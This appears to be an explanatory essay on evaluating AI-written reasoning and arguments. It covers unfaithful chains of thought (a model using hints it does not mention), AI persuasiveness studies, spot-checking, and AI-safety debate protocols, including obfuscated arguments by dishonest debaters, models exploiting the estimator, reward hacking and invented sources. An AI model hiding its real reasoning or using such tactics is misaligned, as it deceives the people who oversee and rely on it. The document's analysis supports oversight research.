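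UProp also adjusts its total for the number of steps, so that long runs don't automatically look more uncertain than short ones. Because of this adjustment, the score ranks runs by risk rather than giving the probability of an error.

### When the written reasoning is not the route to the answer

All methods that score written steps have another weakness, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way. A person can settle on a conclusion and then think of reasons for it, and a model's text can mislead in the same way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The rate may differ for newer models.

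Written reasoning sometimes helps a model reach its answer. In the addition experiment, models could add only a few numbers without it and hundreds with it, so the text must have contributed to the result. This is more likely when a task has too many steps for a model to complete before it starts writing. If the model could answer a short question at once, the reasoning could more easily be a justification written after the fact.

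When a reader uses a model's written steps to predict whether its answer is right, it matters whether those steps produced the answer. Suppose a model's answers are right 90 percent of the time, and one in five of its written chains contains a false step. If the chains produce the answers, the model might be right 100 percent of the time when the chain is sound and 50 percent when it is flawed. Finding a false step should then lower the reader's credence in the answer from 0.9 to 0.5. If the model reaches its answers by a separate route, and errors in the chains are unrelated to errors in the answers, her credence should stay at 0.9 whether or not she finds a false step.

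The written steps can still be worth checking as an argument. If they form a valid proof from true premises, the conclusion is true regardless of how the model found it. The problem therefore matters least in mathematics.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean, like Coq, is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the reader has to trust the program instead of each step, and her doubt about the program doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

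Lean itself could have a fault, but the risk is small because the part that does the final checking is small and people have written independent checkers for its proofs. An author can also add an axiom, even the theorem itself, in which case Lean will accept the circular proof. This is easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses.

It is harder to be sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0 by definition. Someone who translated a theorem about differences without noticing this could end up with a correct proof of a different theorem. Lean can't detect the mistake because it has only the formal version.

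Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.7 in a long informal proof. Lean accepts a formal version, and she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its statement doesn't match the original. If a mismatch would leave her credence at 0.7, her overall credence should rise to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.985. Almost all of her remaining doubt concerns the statement and its definitions, which may take up one page, compared with a hundred for the proof.

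In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, many with Lean proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have a formal version. A company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

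The day after publishing 722 AI-written math manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two were affected because they were related to it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. In mid-October, most of the remaining 719 manuscripts still had no independent review. An advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the collection solves hundreds of open questions, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

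The error rate may be higher than the 0.4 percent suggested by three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody had checked all the other results. It also depends on how OpenAI selected the results, which was to give the model about 4,000 problems and publish what it considered significant. Suppose the model solved 400 of the problems and, for 2 percent of the other 3,600, produced a wrong proof convincing enough to be selected. Then 72 of the 472 selected results, or 15 percent, would be wrong, even though the model produced a convincing error on fewer than one problem in fifty. A Lean proof would expose most such errors, so results with formal versions deserve much more credence than the rest.

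OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and it released only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, for 10 of the 372 groups. People need that information to judge how reliable the model is on a new problem, but a mathematician can determine whether one of the theorems is true without it if she has a Lean proof and has read the statement carefully.

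## Judging an AI argument that is too long to check

A proof assistant can check few arguments outside mathematics. An AI system may write two hundred pages on whether a medicine is safe, and the person deciding may have only an afternoon to read them. She can still ask how the argument reached her, check part of it, or have a second AI system look for faults.

### What the existence of an argument shows

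Being shown a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a reader would see a convincing argument for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose a scholar can make a convincing case for 80 percent of the true claims he is asked to defend and 10 percent of the false ones. His success has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a reader's credence in the claim from 0.5 to 0.89.

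Now suppose a language model can make a convincing case for 95 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones. When it succeeds, the ratio is only 1.06, and her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.51. As a writer becomes equally good at arguing either side, the ratio approaches 1. The model's failures are more informative than its successes, because if it can't make a convincing case, the ratio is 0.05/0.10 and her credence should fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

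Selection has a similar effect. Suppose each draft by a weaker model has a 60 percent chance of being convincing if the claim is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. One convincing draft has a ratio of 6. Now suppose the model writes 20 drafts, which succeed or fail independently, and shows her only the best. She will almost certainly see a convincing draft if the claim is true, but she will also see one 88 percent of the time if it is false, so the ratio falls to 1.14. She can't tell from the draft how many others there were.

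These ratios apply to an argument she finds convincing but hasn't checked. If she confirms that it is valid and that its premises are true, it no longer matters who wrote it or why.

Models may not argue both sides equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, and reports that the models were more persuasive when defending their own opinions. A model's persuasiveness may therefore be a clue to what it believes. But persuasiveness is evidence for the model's claim only if its beliefs tend to be true, which can't be tested with subjective questions.

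### How well AI systems persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing how well AI models and humans persuaded 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They released the first version in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

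| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a model gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

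The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

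The effects had mostly faded five to ten months later. The models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Policy proposals aren't simply true or false, so the experiments don't measure how often a model could convince people of a falsehood. But the models were arguing for positions fixed in advance, and people responded more to the number of claims than to their accuracy. A reader's feeling that a long AI argument has persuaded her is therefore poor evidence that the argument is right.

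### Checking a sample of the steps

A reader without time to check every step might check some at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all essential, and exactly one is wrong. A random sample of 50 steps will include the wrong one 5 percent of the time. Finding no error in the sample is about 1.05 times as likely if the argument has no flaw as if it has one flaw (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95). The reader would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw.

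Sampling is much better at detecting generally careless work. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 93 percent of the time.

She could also consider how often the writer has made mistakes before. For a 95 percent chance that 1,000 independent steps are all correct, the error rate per step must be about 0.00005, since 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. To rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence, she would need to check about 60,000 steps and find no errors, since 0.99995⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

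A less demanding calculation starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. If n checked steps contain no errors, the probability that the next 1,000 are all correct is (n + 1)/(n + 1,001), which reaches 0.95 after about 19,000 checks. Either way, reading the whole argument would be quicker. A record of error-free checks would also be a poor guide if someone had selected this argument because it was convincing, since such selection could favour arguments whose mistakes are hard to see.

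Random checks can be enough when the conclusion would survive a few errors. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that readers should accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. An AI system says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the system must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as supportive. Each random check of one of those papers then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing an error, and eleven checks together have about a 96 percent chance.

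If the system says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a mistake about one of those 50 would reverse the majority, and each check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake. The telephone survey showed the same difference, since "at least 600 Democrats" was a much safer claim than "exactly 629".

### Obfuscated arguments

A second AI system might find the faulty step faster than random checks would. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. They narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can decide directly.

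*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of software. One system writes the code and the other says a function gives the wrong result. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

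Debate works if the honest debater can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often present an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false claim in which every step looks probable and nobody can find the faulty one. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

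The judge sees a long argument and two debaters. One says that a mistake is unlikely enough for her to trust the conclusion, and the other says that there is probably a mistake somewhere. She would see the same disagreement whether the argument was flawed and the critic honest, or the argument was sound and the critic dishonest. Checking a step at random hardly helps her tell these cases apart, because the step will certainly be correct in a sound argument and will be correct 99.9 percent of the time in an obfuscated one with a single flaw among 1,000 steps.

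The critic's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence for the argument if he would probably have found any mistake that existed. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number so large that nobody can find its factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. If a debater says that there are no factors below a certain point and none above it, both debaters may know that he is wrong without knowing which half of his claim is false. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could recognise that the claim is false in this example, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the test would be much easier than finding the factors. In subjects less exact than mathematics, an expert may recognise a suspicious argument only from long experience, which is hard to convey to a judge.

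Barnes and Christiano's debates were about physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debaters' help. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every problem they were studying. In the examples they published, they found no easy way to locate the flaw without looking at every claim.

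Barnes and Christiano also considered whether a judge could identify a dishonest argument by its length, but honest arguments were often just as long. Two honest arguments had 20 to 30 claims each before the debaters had finished expanding them. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

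This evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the researchers had not tested this systematically. The debates show that people can run into the problem in practice, but not how often AI systems would. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

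### Prover-estimator debate

A debater who can't find a mistake can still say how likely each claim is, but the judge must score these probabilities in a way that doesn't reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater will win 98 percent of the time.

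Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to whoever states the true probability. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the actual outcome. Compared with an honest debater, one who states 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.98 gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or 0.02 points, if the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or 5.3 points, if it is false. On average, the dishonest debater loses about 0.09 points per claim.

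Brown-Cohen and colleagues use probabilities to make obfuscation unprofitable. In their *prover-estimator debate*, one AI system, the prover, argues for an answer, and another, the estimator, responds only with probabilities. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability of each subclaim, taking into account whether the earlier ones are true.
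3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In each round before the last, the protocol also checks whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability it gave the claim the subclaims came from. If they don't fit, the prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. Later rounds are worth more points.

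Suppose a claim requires 20 subclaims to be true, and both systems know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.95 individually and still reject the main claim. Its probability is 19/20 for the first subclaim, 18/19 for the second given that the first is true, and so on down to 0 for the last given that all the others are true. The product of these, which is the probability that all 20 are true, is 0. Similarly, in the lottery paradox, each ticket will probably lose, but they cannot all lose.

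The prover now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If it picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.95 is too low, it gains 0.05 points in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. Unlike the critic in ordinary debate, the estimator never has to find the mistake.

An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities lead to even smaller errors in the probability of the main claim. Formally, an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by less than ε always changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρ × ε, where ρ is below 1. In the main theorem, ρ is 1/2.

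For example, suppose a claim is true only if two independent subclaims are both true, and each has probability 1. Lowering each subclaim's probability by 0.05 lowers the claim's probability by about 0.10, so the error doubles and the argument isn't stable. If the claim instead needs any two of three such subclaims, the same change lowers its probability by only 0.007. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could be slightly wrong about every subclaim and badly wrong about the conclusion, and the prover would gain little from pointing to any one error.

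Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, if there is a stable argument and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does. Second, even without a stable argument, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover from profiting from lies on average. Neither result guarantees that the judge will reach the right verdict on any particular question.

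One way to get a stable argument is to find many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and take a majority vote. The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish its independence another way.

Commenting on the forum summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments, and the stability condition excludes proofs that need every step to be correct. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still change people's views, because most who knew of the problem had not realised that it affected only the honest side.

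The proof also assumes that both systems have similar knowledge and abilities. Irving accepted that a much stronger prover could probably make arguments that the estimator couldn't answer.

### Tests and revisions in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and the other as estimator. The debates were about reading-comprehension questions, and larger models replaced the human judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

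Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that would earn the most reward in theory and those that models learn, and say the problem isn't only the models' size. Their experiment can't establish this for larger models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. They also trained it directly on the larger models' answers, which departs from the protocol's reward system.

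Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, changed the rules so that the opponent may either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to dispute. If the objection is correct, the side making the argument loses. The honest strategy is then best for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average.

The sensitivity measure ρ used here is different from the ρ in the stability condition. If an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, the opponent has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of finding a mistake in one run. In the example where a system says that two thirds of papers support a claim, ρ is 4. With three such levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake. If each level had 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would cover about 970,000 claims.

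Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only through questions and answers can do fundamentally better. Fragile arguments therefore still take a lot of work to check under any such protocol. Their protocol protects the judge by rejecting these arguments, even when their conclusions are true, so Barnes's objection still applies.

Other research on debate has been more encouraging. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that sufficiently capable AI judges did better after hearing two stronger models debate than after hearing one model's advice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, reports that training models through debate can make them less likely to learn tricks for pleasing an AI judge. Neither result shows that debate can expose an obfuscated argument.

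A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that honest debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. They could use this freedom to influence what the judge believes about other matters.

### Circular arguments in a debate

Readers of Barnes and Christiano's post disagreed about whether debate could expose beliefs that support each other. One reader argued that most serious disputes are between whole worldviews, in which each false belief is justified by other false beliefs, so comparing proofs would settle nothing. Another replied that opponents could make the same complaint about the first reader's views, since every argument rests on unproven assumptions. But a debate can sometimes show which assumptions have support from observations or documents and which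 have support only from each other.

If three claims support each other in a circle, a debater who keeps asking for reasons will bring the judge back to the first claim after three questions. A circle of 50 claims is harder to expose. In a debate of ten rounds, the judge would see ten different claims, each with a reason. She would then have to decide whether the last one was true, using separate evidence if she had any. If she accepted it because it sounded plausible, she might never learn that the argument was circular.

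Barnes and Christiano found that, with more rounds, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could decide. They proposed deducting a small part of a debater's score for each further question. If neither debater is willing to accept the deduction, the debate ends, and if both are, the system chooses between them at random.

The penalty for asking a question affects whether debaters will trace a long circular argument. Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses 5 for each question. Following a circle of 50 claims back to its start would lose 250 points, so no debater would do it. With a penalty of 1 point per question, it would lose only 50 and could be worthwhile, but dishonest debaters could then ask more useless questions too.

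Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Each debater could then see the other's whole argument and wouldn't need to follow the circle one question at a time. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

The model could prevent circles in those arguments by writing them as graphs of numbered claims, in which each claim may rest only on lower-numbered claims or named outside sources. No chain of reasons could then return to where it started, and a program could instantly check thousands of claims for violations. The same program could list the claims that have no outside source anywhere in their chain of support, and the claims that support the most others.

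This rule has gaps. A model could state the same claim twice in different words and give the two versions different numbers. An outside source might also have taken its information from the conclusion, as when the expert dated the paper from the letter. A program that is given only the graph can't detect either problem, so someone still has to look at the sources.

### An AI-written argument about the letter

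Suppose the historian asks a language model to argue that her letter dates from 1794. There are ten possible years, and she initially considers them equally likely. The model writes:

1. A museum's catalogue of watermarks dates this paper to 1794.
2. The writer used paper in the year it was made.
3. Three biographies date the letter to 1794.
4. The letter describes a flood, and the parish register records one in 1794.
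5. In a letter of 1795, the writer's sister mentions receiving this letter the year before.
6. So the letter dates from 1794.

The historian first asks which claims are essential. The evidence from the paper depends on both the watermark and the writer's habit, so it fails if either claim is false. The biographies, the flood and the sister's letter each count as evidence without the others. No single claim is essential to the conclusion, so multiplying her credences in all five would give it far too low a probability.

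She then asks which lines of support are independent. All three biographers took the year from one catalogue of the writer's letters, so she counts them as one source. She also checks whether the catalogue's compiler had relied on the flood, because then the catalogue and the flood would not be separate evidence. He had instead used an account book that recorded the writer's postage.

Next she looks for any step that depends on the conclusion. The museum has no dated sheet with this watermark, and its staff took the year from her letter. The watermark therefore gives her no evidence about the date, and she doesn't need to check the writer's habit.

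Finally, she checks what she can outside the argument. The parish register records a flood in 1794 and another in one of the other nine years. She thinks a letter from a flood year has a 0.2 chance of describing a flood, and a letter from any other year 0.01. The average for the nine years other than 1794 is (0.2 + 8 × 0.01)/9, or 0.031, so the likelihood ratio for 1794 is about 6.4. The archive the model named has no letter from the sister, and the historian finds no other trace of one. A model that invents sources could have invented this one whatever the true date, so she gives the missing letter a ratio of 1. She also becomes more suspicious of the model's other unchecked claims.

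| Evidence for 1794 | Likelihood ratio if she trusts the argument | Likelihood ratio after her questions |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 8 | 1 |
| Biographies | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 4 |
| Flood | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Sister's letter | 20 | 1 |
| All together | about 65,500 | about 26 |
| Credence in 1794 | above 0.999 | 0.74 |

Her credence is still much higher than the 0.1 she started with, and most of the remaining uncertainty depends on the account book, which she hasn't seen. If the book had no entry for this letter, the biographies would lose their support and her credence would fall to about 0.42. If she found a clear entry for 1794 and gave it a likelihood ratio of 40 in place of the biographies' 4, her credence would rise to about 0.97.
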